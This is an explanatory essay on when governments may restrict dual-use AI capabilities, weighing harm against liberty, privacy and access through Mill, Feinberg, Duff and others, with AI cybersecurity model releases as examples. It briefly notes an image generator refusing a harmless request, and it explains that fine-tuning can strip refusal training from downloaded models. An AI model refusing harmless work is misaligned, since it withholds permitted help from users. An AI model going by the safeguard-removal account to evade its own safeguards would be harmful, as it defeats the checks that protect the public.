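# When governments should restrict dangerous AI capabilities: weighing harm against liberty, privacy and access

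## What it means to restrict an AI capability

An AI capability restriction is a rule or measure that, before any harm has happened, limits what an AI model can do, who has access to that ability, or what people may use it for. Companies restrict their own models, and governments can order them to. The usual argument for a restriction is that some people will use the ability to hurt others, while opponents usually argue that other people will lose lawful uses of it.

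Software security is a clear example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. OpenBSD's maintainers need to know about such a flaw to repair it, but the same search would give the same information to someone who wants to knock out a firewall.

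Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In a progress note also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that by late May about 50 partners had found over ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and that checking, disclosing and patching them was now the slow part of the work. The restriction gave these defenders a head start, which counts in its favour. But defenders outside the programme could not use the model, and anyone with a comparable tool could still exploit the flaws that nobody had patched.

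OpenAI, a rival developer, started from a similar view of the problem. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes cybersecurity as a field where AI progress can both strengthen defences and bring new risks. OpenAI responded by widening access and checking users more, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April. In September it went further with the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, a model that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places the model at the "Critical" threshold in the company's own scheme for rating dangerous abilities, and justifies the release by its stronger safeguards.

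### Capability, use and product

A capability is something a model can do when asked competently, whether or not its maker intends or permits it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, adds that a capability includes how well the model does the task and under what conditions.

A use is what a person does with a capability. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of asking a model for the most effective ways to hack a particular network, which either a criminal or the security professional protecting the network might do. A capability is dual-use if it serves both lawful and harmful purposes. Misuse is the intentional use of AI to cause harm, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Anderljung and Hazell concede that what counts as harmful is contested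 and political, and they limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

A product consists of a model plus the interface, filters and terms of service through which customers use it. The same capability can underlie very different products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run the company's flaw-finding model in the background and give the customer only a list of suggested patches or an alert. The customer cannot ask the model for an attack. Another product, Claude Fable 5, made the model available to the general public but blocked dual-use security work.

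Safeguards limit users' access to a capability without removing it from the model. They include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and checking users. This distinction matters when a law refers loosely to "dangerous models", because the law may be meant to restrict the capability itself, the way it is sold, or what a few customers do with it, and each requires a different remedy.

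### From logging to a criminal offence

The table lists the main forms of restriction from mildest to most severe and describes what happens to each once people have downloaded the model.

| Restriction | What it does | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The provider records requests and answers and looks for signs of misuse | Gone: the developer sees nothing |
| Output filters | Software blocks some answers before they reach the user | Gone, if the person running the copy leaves them out |
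| Identity checks | The provider establishes who a user is before giving access | Gone |
| Access for vetted users only | The provider opens the capability to people who show a lawful need for it | Gone |
| Withheld weights | The developer keeps the trained model on servers it controls | Too late: nobody can recall the copies |
| Removal in training | The developer keeps the relevant material out of what the model learns from | Travels with the copy, though researchers dispute how well it lasts |
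| Market ban | The law forbids anyone to sell or offer the tool | Makes copies harder to find; existing ones still run |
| Criminal offence | The law punishes people for making or possessing the tool | Covers whoever holds the copy, if the authorities find out |

Filters impose little burden on most users until they block a harmless request. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat. Filters have since improved, and providers can now vary them by user. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk.

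Identity checks and vetting are often combined. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. If approved, they can analyse malware or confirm that a flaw is real. The middle tier, which is required for developing attack tools, is open only to organisations. A small security-testing firm without better-known credentials must show, among other things, that it has been in business for a year and employs two certified testers. The highest tier covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and election interference, are forbidden in every tier.

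The table orders restrictions by how much lawful use each tends to take away. Ranking them by their effect on privacy would give a different order. Logging, for example, leaves a user able to do everything but exposes everything the user types. Removing a capability in training exposes nobody, but vaccine researchers lose the capability along with poisoners. Anyone who calls one restriction milder than another therefore needs to specify for whom and in what respect.

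### What a downloaded model escapes

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains why the controls in the upper rows of the table fail for such models. User checks, filters and monitoring all depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model, and releasing the weights gives up that control. The admission is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open-weight models.

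Refusal training stays in the downloaded file, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Not every wrongdoer needs the skill to do this, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and post the result for others to download. Tse and colleagues add, however, that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter, so the main worry with those models is well-resourced actors.

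Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Developers can still delay publication. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then opened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Withholding weights altogether works as long as nobody steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

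Removing a capability in training looks like the exception, since a person who downloads a model cannot simply switch on what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several mid-sized language models from scratch. For some models, they first removed documents about dual-use biology; the strictest filter discarded about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after training, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information that a user supplied, for instance through a search tool.

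Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-examined the same models and concluded that filtering may add little or no lasting protection against tampering. Removing knowledge in training still means that the file people download does not start out with it, but it is not safe to assume more than that.

The legal measures at the bottom of the table apply to people and don't change the model file itself. So a government worried about an open-weight model has most of its mild options before release. After release, it must choose among measures that are severe, unreliable or both.

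### Liberty, privacy, access and innovation

Liberty, the freedom to act without someone else's permission, is one of four values that compete with the prevention of harm. Restricting an AI capability can limit the liberty of the developer who wants to build and publish a model, the user who wants to work with it, and the recipient who wants to read what it produces. A restriction may affect only some of these people. An order to withhold a model's weights first limits the developer, while a compulsory filter limits the user and anyone who would have read the answer. Under the harm principle, which holds that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, a government must justify a restriction to each person whose liberty it limits.

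Bengio and colleagues define privacy as a person's right to control how others access or process data about them. Privacy can be a reason for or against a restriction. DeepNude, an application that altered photographs to remove people's clothing, violated the privacy of the people pictured, and Anderljung and Hazell say it would be better if this capability did not exist. Other restrictions protect the public by checking users more closely. Anthropic requires most participants in its verification programme to let it retain their data. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported in June 2026 that the company could also ask ordinary customers for government identification and biometric data, without specifying when. Limits on open-weight models also reduce privacy, because people run these models on their own machines to avoid sending sensitive data to anyone.

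Access concerns who is left without the tool. It differs from liberty because a person may be legally free to use a model and still have no way to get it. Anthropic's verification programme excludes users of its free plan, and a skilled individual cannot move above the lowest tier without an organisation. Access can also vary by country. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and Bengio and colleagues warn that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk missing the benefits of AI.

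When a capability is restricted, the innovation lost is what people would have made with it. Developers adapt open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, often for users whom the original company would not have served. Safety research can suffer too. Anderljung and Hazell point out that academics who lose access to the most advanced models also lose the means to scrutinise them. The loss of innovation is easy to underestimate because no one sees the products that would have been built.

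No fixed ranking of harm prevention, liberty, privacy and access will work in every case. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) observe in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that people readily agree AI should protect privacy, yet most would presumably give up some privacy for life-saving medical treatments. How much they would give up varies between groups and cultures, and there may be no obvious way to resolve those differences.

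### Wrong unless something outweighs it

Philosophers call an act prima facie wrong when there is a real moral reason against it that other reasons may outweigh. Suppose you have promised to drive a friend to the airport, and on the way to pick her up you find a neighbour collapsed in the street. You should stop and help, but breaking the promise is still prima facie wrong. The reason against breaking it remains, so you should phone your friend and perhaps pay for her taxi. If a doctor had already taken charge of the neighbour, you should have driven on to keep your promise.

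"Prima facie" is Latin for "at first sight", but when an act is prima facie wrong, there is a real reason against it that remains after closer inspection. It may be prima facie wrong to give everyone a model that finds software flaws when some people will foreseeably use it to break into hospital systems. It may also be prima facie wrong to take the model away from the people who keep those systems running. To decide between the two, a government needs to answer three questions.

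To establish a reason to restrict the capability, someone has to show that it contributes to a kind of harm the state may act against.

Whether anything outweighs that reason depends on how harm weighs against liberty, privacy and access. It also depends on the balance between the harm a restriction prevents and the lawful use it blocks, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

A milder restriction might be to allow only a tool that returns software patches but never attack code, which may give a hospital most of what it wants from the model. If attackers can do little with such a tool, the danger of attacks is no reason to keep it from the hospital.

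## Harm and wrongdoing as reasons to forbid

The best-known rule about when a society may coerce its members comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that the only legitimate purpose of using power over an adult against his will is "to prevent harm to others". Others may reason or plead with a man who is harming only himself, but they may not force him to stop. Mill applied the rule to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties, but not to the treatment of children. On this view, a government may keep an AI model from an adult only if it can show that his having it would harm someone else, not because he would be happier or wiser without it.

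Later in *On Liberty*, Mill warned that although only harm can justify interference, it does not always do so. Anyone who enters an overcrowded profession or beats a rival in an examination gains from another person's loss, and society rightly allows it unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. A translator whose clients switch to an AI model suffers a real loss, but under Mill's argument she has no claim to a ban. If a burglar uses the same model to steal a company's customer records, the company does have a claim against the burglar, but it is harder to say whether it can also demand a ban on the model.

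Mill also thought that when a law aims to make something hard to obtain, such as poison, the serious objection is that it restricts the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. By the same reasoning, a ban on publishing a model needs a justification that its would-be users could accept, even if only the developer risks a penalty.

As Edwards points out in *Harm Principles*, Mill's principle is a constraint on coercion, which must aim to prevent harm to others. A law with that aim may still be unacceptable because it is too vague to follow or violates freedom of expression. By contrast, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg claimed in *Harm to Self* (1986) that the need to prevent harm to others is always a relevant reason for a criminal law, though other reasons may outweigh it. He also accepted the prevention of serious offence as a reason, so on his view a state could sometimes forbid conduct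 that harms no one.

### Harm as a wrongful setback

Mill never gave a general definition of harm. Feinberg defined it as a setback to someone's interests caused by an act that violates their rights. A tennis professional who loses a final suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged her, so she has not been harmed in this sense. A hospital that hires a security firm to break into its network has agreed to the break-in, so it isn't wronged even if a server crashes. If a stranger breaks in without permission and crashes the server, the hospital has been harmed in Feinberg's sense.

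This definition does not help a legislator compare a minor harm that is almost certain with a catastrophe that is very unlikely. Feinberg (1984), in *The moral limits of the criminal law*, treated the gravity of a harm and its probability as separate quantities and proposed maxims for combining them. The graver a possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before the state may forbid conduct that threatens it, and vice versa. The legislator then weighs the risk, which combines gravity and probability, against the value of the conduct to the person engaging in it and to everyone else. For example, an ambulance driver on the way to an emergency may take a corner at a speed for which the police should stop a joyrider, although the danger to pedestrians is the same.

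Suppose one AI model makes it slightly easier to write spam and another makes it slightly easier to grow a dangerous virus. Even if both raise the chance of misuse by the same amount, Feinberg's maxims give much more support to restricting the virus model. If that model also speeds up the search for vaccines, that benefit counts against restricting it. But the maxims provide no common unit for comparing deaths avoided with vaccines delayed, so two legislators could accept every maxim and still vote differently. Feinberg conceded that, with such maxims added, the harm principle "loses all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

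He also considered activities that are harmful in total even though many instances are harmless, and looked for rules that would neither permit them all nor prohibit them all. Using an AI model is such an activity when thousands of people use it to repair software and a few use it to attack software.

### Two rules under one name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* distinguishes two rules that people may mean by "the harm principle." Under the harmful conduct principle, a state may make an act a crime only if the act is harmful or unreasonably risks harm. Under the harm prevention principle, it may do so only if criminalizing the act is necessary to prevent harm and does not cause harm disproportionate to the harm prevented.

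The harmful conduct principle and the harm prevention principle can lead to different conclusions about gun possession. Owning a gun does not in itself harm anyone, and many owners keep theirs safely, so under the harmful conduct principle a government may not forbid them to own one. Under the harm prevention principle it might be allowed to, because what matters is the effect of forbidding everyone to own a gun. If a general ban would save lives that no other measure would, and its burdens would not be disproportionate, the ban can be justified even though it also covers careful owners.

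The results can be reversed for drug use. Suppose taking a certain drug unreasonably risks harm. A ban may still hand production to criminal gangs, who make the drug more dangerous. It may also discourage users from seeing a doctor and leave them with criminal records that lose them jobs. In that case, the harmful conduct principle permits the ban but the harm prevention principle rules it out.

Suppose a legislature proposes to ban the use of any AI model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. A hospital's network administrator who runs such a model on her own servers harms nobody and, if she is competent, takes no unreasonable risk. The harmful conduct principle therefore rules out the blanket ban, which would make her a criminal, but allows a narrower offence of using the model to break into someone else's network. The narrower offence could easily fail the harm prevention principle,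 though, because most countries already punish people for breaking into computers. The legislature would have to show that the new offence would stop attacks that existing law does not, perhaps by letting the police step in earlier.

The harm prevention principle could even support the blanket offence, if it would stop enough attackers. But the legislature would also have to count the harm the law itself would do. A law that ended searches like those of Anthropic's partners would leave many flaws for attackers to find. Edwards adds that people who fear prosecution also avoid lawful activities close to the forbidden one. If the law allowed security testers only weaker tools, some might give up testing altogether for fear of breaking it.

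Supplying a model differs from using it because one supplier can create the risk from every user. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 would attack a hospital. An innocent user's use is safe, but a developer who publishes the model to a million people should expect ten attackers. Publishing can therefore unreasonably risk harm even though nearly every use is innocent. Whether it does depends on how serious the attacks would be, how much good the other users would do, and whether a safer form of release would have kept most of that good.

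A ban on publishing a model may fail the harm prevention principle even if publishing it is reckless. If people can already download an equally capable model from another country, punishing one domestic publisher will stop few attacks. A ban could prevent much more harm if no comparable model exists and the ban takes effect before the first copy is released.

The harm prevention principle gets much of its appeal from the damage criminal law itself does. Prison harms people by design, and also damages their families and later careers. An accusation can ruin someone's prospects even without a conviction. John Gardner, a philosopher of law, argues in *Crime* that criminal law does so much damage to people's lives that it needs every justification available.

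Some defenders of the principle also argue that legislators tend to undervalue ways of life unlike their own and to underestimate the harm their policies do to people in very different circumstances. Few legislators, for example, have worked as network security testers. Requiring them to show that a law is necessary and proportionate would correct some of these errors, though it would also block some good laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument is incomplete until someone shows how often legislators would err without the rule, and whether another rule would prevent the same errors with fewer drawbacks.

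### Wrongdoing as a reason in itself

Both harm principles have trouble with serious wrongs that harm nobody. Most people would want the law to forbid a man from sexually violating an unconscious woman, even if she never found out and suffered no later effects, but harm alone does not easily explain why. Feinberg's definition raises a similar doubt. If only wrongful setbacks count as harms, perhaps the wrong is what matters, and a wrong without a setback could matter too.

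Legal moralists hold that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason to make it a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* describes their position as having two steps. The legislator identifies a wrong, which provides a prima facie reason for coercion, and then asks whether other considerations defeat that reason. Many wrongs therefore end up outside the criminal law, though critics have often described legal moralists as wanting to punish all immorality.

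Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, holds that every kind of wrong, even a breach of contract or a betrayal between friends, gives the state some reason to criminalise it. He avoids absurd results by weighing that reason against others. One opposing reason is always present, because coercing people reduces their opportunities and makes it less likely that they will freely choose to do right. Antony Duff, in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism* (2012), argues that only public wrongs, those committed within the shared life of citizens, are the criminal law's business even in principle. If a man gets an AI model to write a cruel letter to his brother, on Moore's view the state has a weak and easily defeated reason to punish him, while Duff could treat the letter as a private matter that gives the state no such reason.

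Privacy can be a decisive reason not to criminalize an act, even when the act is clearly wrong. The English judge Patrick Devlin thought adultery was wrong but opposed making it a crime. One objection to such a law is that it would involve official surveillance of intimate relationships. A law against asking a model on one's own laptop for cruel or dangerous text has the same problem. Only the user sees the request, so the police could enforce the law only by searching people's computers or requiring software that reports what users ask.

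Enforcing a ban can also do harm through its effect on the market. Moore argues that outlawing prostitution restricts supply to people willing to break the law, which raises prices and draws in organised crime. A ban on hacking tools could similarly leave the trade to sellers who don't vet their customers. A law may also be self-defeating if it departs too far from accepted norms, since citizens will not stigmatise the offence and officials will find ways not to enforce it. If the police cannot enforce a law with tolerable fairness, that is another reason not to pass it.

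Legal moralism also needs an account of which acts are wrong. Devlin relied on what members of a society strongly believed, and he thought a society that stopped enforcing its shared morality would disintegrate. H. L. A. Hart replied that a society can change its morality without ceasing to exist. Moore rejects Devlin's test and asks whether the act really is wrong. Suppose many people found a new AI model repellent. Under Devlin's test, their reaction would be a reason to ban it if it were strong enough, whereas Moore would first ask whom the model's makers or users had wronged, or what duty they had breached.

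### Permissible, or wrong but unpunished

When someone says that other values "outweigh" the case against an act, they may mean that the act is permissible after all, or that it is still wrong but the state should not punish it. Devlin and Moore illustrate the difference. Devlin thought gay sex was wrong but argued in the 1960s that the law should tolerate it. Moore agrees that it should not be a crime, but his reason is that there is nothing wrong with it.

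Suppose a developer gives hospitals a flaw-finding model after careful checks, knowing that a dishonest employee somewhere may misuse it. If the hospitals' need for the model is great enough and no safer version would meet that need, the developer acts permissibly and does not deserve blame for supplying it. The risk of misuse is still a reason to monitor the model and help anyone who is attacked.

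Suppose a student, with no good reason, uses a model on his own laptop to get into his flatmate's messages. His freedom to use computers does not make this right. A prosecutor might still decline to prosecute if proving the case would require searching every device in the flat. The flatmate can sue him or move out, and the university can discipline him. None of these responses would make sense if the value of liberty had made his act permissible.

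The two claims also depend on different evidence. If hospitals could do equally well with a tool that only returns patches, that would undermine the developer's defence, because the risk would no longer bring any benefit. It would not change the judgment about the student. The decision not to prosecute him depends on how expensive and intrusive enforcement would be, so a cheap way to prove what he did without invading privacy would strengthen the case for punishing him.

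Governments often have to judge both whether supplying a model is wrong and whether to prosecute those who supply it. A model's defensive value may make it permissible to supply it to hospitals but still wrong to supply it to anonymous buyers. If the state then declines to prosecute small sellers because it cannot find most of them, it is not conceding that they may sell, and it can still warn buyers and help victims sue.

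### Filters and limits

In *On Criminalization* (1994), Jonathan Schonsheck organises these considerations into three filters that a proposed crime should have to pass. At the principles filter, the legislator asks whether the conduct falls within the state's moral authority at all, for example under a harm principle. At the presumptions filter, the legislator presumes in favour of liberty and looks for a less coercive measure that would work. At the pragmatics filter, the legislator asks what would happen if the state enacted and enforced the law, and whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

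A proposal to make it a crime to publish the weights of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws may pass the principles filter if publication unreasonably endangers other people, though that depends on how far a publisher must answer for what strangers later choose to do. At the presumptions filter, the proposal must be compared with less coercive alternatives. A rule that required developers to give security teams access some months before publication, as Z.AI did voluntarily with GLM-5.3, might prevent much of the harm without making anyone a criminal. If such a delay would not be enough, the proposal must still pass the pragmatics filter, where foreign publishers and existing copies are a problem. Prosecutors might convict a few domestic hobbyists while the most dangerous copies stay online.

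The order of the filters affects the result because a government that began with costs and benefits could ban harmless conduct on the grounds that the ban was cheap and popular. Under Schonsheck's scheme, such a proposal fails before anyone calculates its benefits.

Douglas Husak's *Overcriminalization* (2008) divides the limits on criminal law by their origin. His internal limits come from the criminal law itself and from the seriousness of punishing people. An offence must address a nontrivial harm or evil and cover only wrongful conduct. Offenders must deserve their punishment, and those who want the law must bear the burden of proof. His external limits come from a theory of what states may do. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and reach no further than necessary. Courts apply similar requirements when they test whether a limit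 on a right is proportionate.

Making it a crime to file a model's safety report a day late would probably fail Husak's internal limits, since the lapse is trivial and the person responsible hardly deserves punishment. A ban on publishing dangerous weights might satisfy the internal limits but fail an external one, because it may not directly advance the state's interest in security if people can still get equivalent foreign models.

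Duff complains that Husak looks for constraints on criminalisation but says little about which state interests give positive reasons for it. His own account starts with a problem that citizens have reason to tackle together. They might first try information and persuasion, and then taxes, licences, safety rules, civil claims for damages or even an outright prohibition. None of these measures yet creates a crime. Duff would make breaches of the rules criminal only if the conduct is wrongful, it calls for a collective response instead of a private lawsuit, and there is good reason for that response to emphasise the wrong.

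An attack on a hospital meets all of Duff's conditions. It is plainly wrong, its victims should not have to pursue the attacker alone, and compensating them without condemning the attack would fail to take the wrong seriously. A developer's failure to keep proper access logs may also be wrongful, and the public has an interest in it. But if the main aim is to fix the logs, an inspector who can order repairs may be more useful than a trial.

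### Must a crime be a wrong?

Duff and Husak both accept the wrongfulness constraint, the rule that a state may criminalise only morally wrongful conduct. For dual-use AI, this constraint matters most when a government wants to forbid mere possession. A researcher might keep a hacking-capable model on an offline computer in a locked room to study how its safeguards fail. A law against possessing the model would make her a criminal even though she has endangered nobody.

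One defence of the constraint, the argument from conviction, is that convicting someone censures her, which conveys that she did something morally wrong. If she did not, the state has told a damaging falsehood about her. Another defence, the argument from punishment, is that punishing someone intentionally harms her and exposes her to stigma, and people have a right against such treatment unless they have acted wrongly. Either argument, if sound, would protect the researcher.

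Both have weak points. Criminal law may not always censure or stigmatise, since few people think a minor parking offender is wicked. Even where a conviction does send a false message, saving lives might matter more than avoiding the falsehood.

The legal philosopher Victor Tadros challenges the argument from punishment with a case about guns. Suppose that banning gun possession would save many lives, and the state punishes a man who safely keeps a gun because he likes how it looks on his wall. Tadros thinks the man may have no valid complaint. He could very easily have done without the gun, and if the state spared everyone who possessed one safely, more people would keep guns in the mistaken belief that they were safe too, and some people would be killed as a result. If Tadros is right, it is sometimes permissible for the state to punish a person who has done nothing morally wrong.

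The reply is weaker when applied to the researcher than to the man with the gun. People do misjudge how securely they store software, so an exemption for anyone who believes she is careful would be dangerous. But the researcher cannot easily do without the model, because her work is to study it. Tadros's argument is most persuasive when giving something up is a small sacrifice, so it is stronger against people who collect dangerous models than against people who need them. A legislature could partly address this problem by exempting researchers whose storage an inspector has checked.

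Tadros also describes a case in which people carry knives only because others do. Carrying one for self-defence may then be permissible. If only a criminal ban would persuade enough people to leave their knives at home, the ban would remove the need to carry one for self-defence, and doing so would become wrong. Tadros concludes that the state may sometimes criminalise conduct that was not wrong beforehand.

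Duff answers that the wrongfulness constraint requires only that conduct be wrong independently of the criminal law, and that another law may make it wrong. Nobody could do wrong by breaking a speed limit before speed limits existed. But once a community adopts a justified rule for public safety, citizens ought to follow it, and the state may then punish them for breaking it. Duff thinks a regulation against carrying knives works the same way, provided that people who really need a knife for self-defence can say so in court.

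This can reconcile the constraint with an offence of possessing certain models, but it also makes the constraint easier to satisfy, because a government could regulate possession first and then punish people for breaching the regulation. Much therefore depends on whether the regulation was justified. The researcher can argue that a rule against possession serves no safety purpose in her case, as an expert driver might say about a speed limit on an empty road. Duff replies that she should obey anyway, because the rule protects the public and burdens her no more than citizens can reasonably accept. If the rule ends her research, she has grounds to deny that the burden is reasonable.

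### Licences and fines instead of convictions

A conviction leaves a criminal record that can last for decades and, depending on the crime, can deprive a person of the vote, a profession, entry to other countries, or access to housing and insurance. A regulator who refuses a licence or fines a company need not condemn anyone as a wrongdoer. The arguments from conviction and punishment are therefore much weaker as reasons to limit regulation. A government can require careful developers to test their models before release without implying that people who build untested models are bad.

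Duff and Marshall (2015) point out that Mill meant his harm principle to limit every exercise of political or even social coercion, whereas Feinberg was concerned only with criminal law. A government that follows Mill must therefore show that a compulsory licence prevents harm to others, even if nobody could go to prison for lacking one. A follower of Feinberg needs a further argument to show that the principle limits licensing at all.

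Philosophers disagree about how much justification a milder sanction needs. Joseph Raz, who also defended a harm principle, argued that every form of coercion invades a person's autonomy and that none can restrict only the person's bad choices. Critics find this exaggerated. After his conviction for drink-driving, the English footballer Jermaine Pennant was still allowed to play in the top division while wearing an electronic tag. He kept plenty of worthwhile options, and a company that pays a modest fine and fixes its access controls has lost even less.

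The case for requiring personal fault is also weaker when the penalty is a fine on a company. It is difficult to prove that a particular executive knew about a faulty safeguard, and a large company can spread responsibility among many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites corporate health and safety rules as a case where heavy fines without proof of fault may protect the public and avoid the destructive effects of imprisonment. A government could likewise fine a large AI developer for failures of access control without proving fault.

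Even so, regulatory sanctions can be severe. A fixed fine that a large developer barely notices could close a volunteer project. A security tester who loses her licence may lose her livelihood, whereas a minor criminal fine would have let her keep working. The objections to punishing harmless conduct also apply again if the state brings criminal charges against people who carry on without a licence.

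Criminal defendants also get protections that people facing a regulator may lack. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but an applicant for a licence usually has to prove that she is fit to hold it. A small security firm that has to meet Anthropic's conditions for access already bears that burden. If a government made such conditions compulsory, a competent newcomer could lose access to the model without anyone accusing her of wrongdoing, so she would need at least written reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal to an independent body.

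## Forbidding tools and risks before anyone is hurt

A capability restriction takes effect before anyone has done wrong, and most of the people it burdens would never do wrong. For example, most firms that lose access to a model that finds software flaws would have used it to fix them. Mill discussed this problem in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, using the sale of poisons as his example.

### Mill on poisons

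Mill accepted that a government may take precautions against crime as well as punish it. He trusted this power less than the power to punish, because almost anything a free person does makes some crime easier. If making a crime easier were enough to justify a ban, a government could ban nearly anything, including ladders because they help burglars and cars because they help bank robbers.

Mill wrote that if people bought poison only to commit murder, it would be right to forbid anyone to make or sell it. But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects those buyers too. He therefore considered several milder measures and how each would burden honest buyers.

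Mill thought the law could make sellers label poison as dangerous without any loss of liberty, since no buyer can wish not to know that it is poisonous. He rejected a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate, because it would always cost money and would sometimes stop people from getting poison for lawful uses. Later in the chapter, he remarks that any price increase is a prohibition for people who cannot pay it. Anthropic's rule that a small security firm must employ two certified testers before it can get certain abilities similarly excludes a firm that can afford only one.

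Mill preferred to have sellers of poison keep a register. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what he sold and how much, and what the buyer said it was for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. Mill called this "preappointed evidence", a phrase from the legal reformer Jeremy Bentham. The register would make it hard to poison someone without getting caught, just as signatures and witnesses make it hard to fake a contract. People could still buy poison, but the police could trace the sale. This depends on a seller keeping the register, though, and a person who copies an AI model from a friend doesn't need a seller.

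The register takes away some of the buyer's privacy, but Mill thought it involved no infringement of liberty worth taking into account. That is plausible for a farmer poisoning rats, but less so for a man who takes a dangerous drug for an illness he is hiding from his employer. An AI provider that kept such a register would have a record of who asked what, and why. If that record leaked, a woman who had asked how to find the tracking software her violent husband put on her phone could be in danger. Mill's main concern was whether honest people could still get what they wanted. She can, so that concern doesn't cover the danger to her.

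Sidgwick, in *The Elements of Politics*, also supported recording the names and addresses of people who buy poison. He thought the burden so slight that no one would hesitate to impose it if experience showed it worked at all. For a heavier restriction, he thought a government had to weigh the annoyance and cost, including the losses of businesses forced to use a more expensive process, against the harm that experience showed the restriction could prevent. He did not think any general rule could settle how far to go, except that a milder measure is usually better if it is effective. Judging by experience is difficult for a new AI capability, because nobody has yet seen what happens when a government restricts it.

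Both philosophers were more willing to control traders than customers. Mill would have allowed only people of known good conduct to sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and would have taken away a pub's licence if criminals used it to plan offences. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs just to make drink harder to get, because that would inconvenience everyone on account of the few who would abuse it. On this view, a government could license AI providers and close down one that repeatedly helped criminals, but could not limit the number of providers just to reduce access. Mill also thought the law could impose special restrictions on a person already convicted of violence while drunk, which suggests it is easier to justify barring a convicted fraudster from a tool than barring the public.

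### A tool made for crime

Suppose a programmer writes a scam kit that copies a young man's voice from a short recording, phones his grandparents, and begs them for bail money. The programmer sells the kit to anyone. Suppose also that a company publishes the weights of a general voice model. People who have lost their speech to illness use it to talk in their own voices, and small publishers use it to make audiobooks, but a competent programmer could adapt it into a similar kit. A hobbyist who collects malicious software keeps a copy of the original kit on a disk, but has never used it on anyone or given it away.

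None of these three has defrauded a grandparent. If someone does lose money, it will be because of a later choice, usually another person's, which makes the harm remote. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) discusses the kinds of remote harm that the criminal law theorist Andreas von Hirsch distinguishes. Sometimes the harm depends on someone else's decision, as when a man leaves a gun in his car and a thief shoots somebody with it. Sometimes it happens only if many people do the same thing, as when a whole town throws its rubbish into the river. And sometimes the law forbids conduct that is usually risky, such as driving over the blood alcohol limit, even though a particular driver may be safe.

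The kit maker and the company are in a similar position to the man with the gun in his car. Andrew Simester and von Hirsch developed a theory of when such people should answer for the later crime. Ferzan (2013) explains and criticises it in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*. Simester and von Hirsch start with a weighing much like Feinberg's. The legislator weighs the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of choice, then checks that the law would not violate rights such as privacy or free expression.

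Simester and von Hirsch think this exercise gives too little protection to people whose conduct is harmful only because of what someone else does. It treats liberty as one consideration among others, without specifying how much it should count. If a crime were likely enough, the state could punish anyone who had made it more likely. But people have a right to be treated as separate individuals, each responsible for their own actions. The legislator must therefore also show that it is fair to impute the later crime to the person who made it possible.

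It is fair, they argue, if that person was involved in the criminal's choice in the right way. Urging a crime or advising the criminal counts as involvement, but merely behaving in a way that others might imitate does not. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* objects to punishment where the connection is even weaker, as when quiet street beggars are punished for supposedly signalling to robbers, by their presence, that nobody polices the area.

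Simester and von Hirsch judge suppliers by the core function of the product they supply. Unlike a car, a military flamethrower has no legitimate uses, so anyone who supplies such a product endorses its use. In borderline cases, they think the law should require proof that the supplier intended a criminal use.

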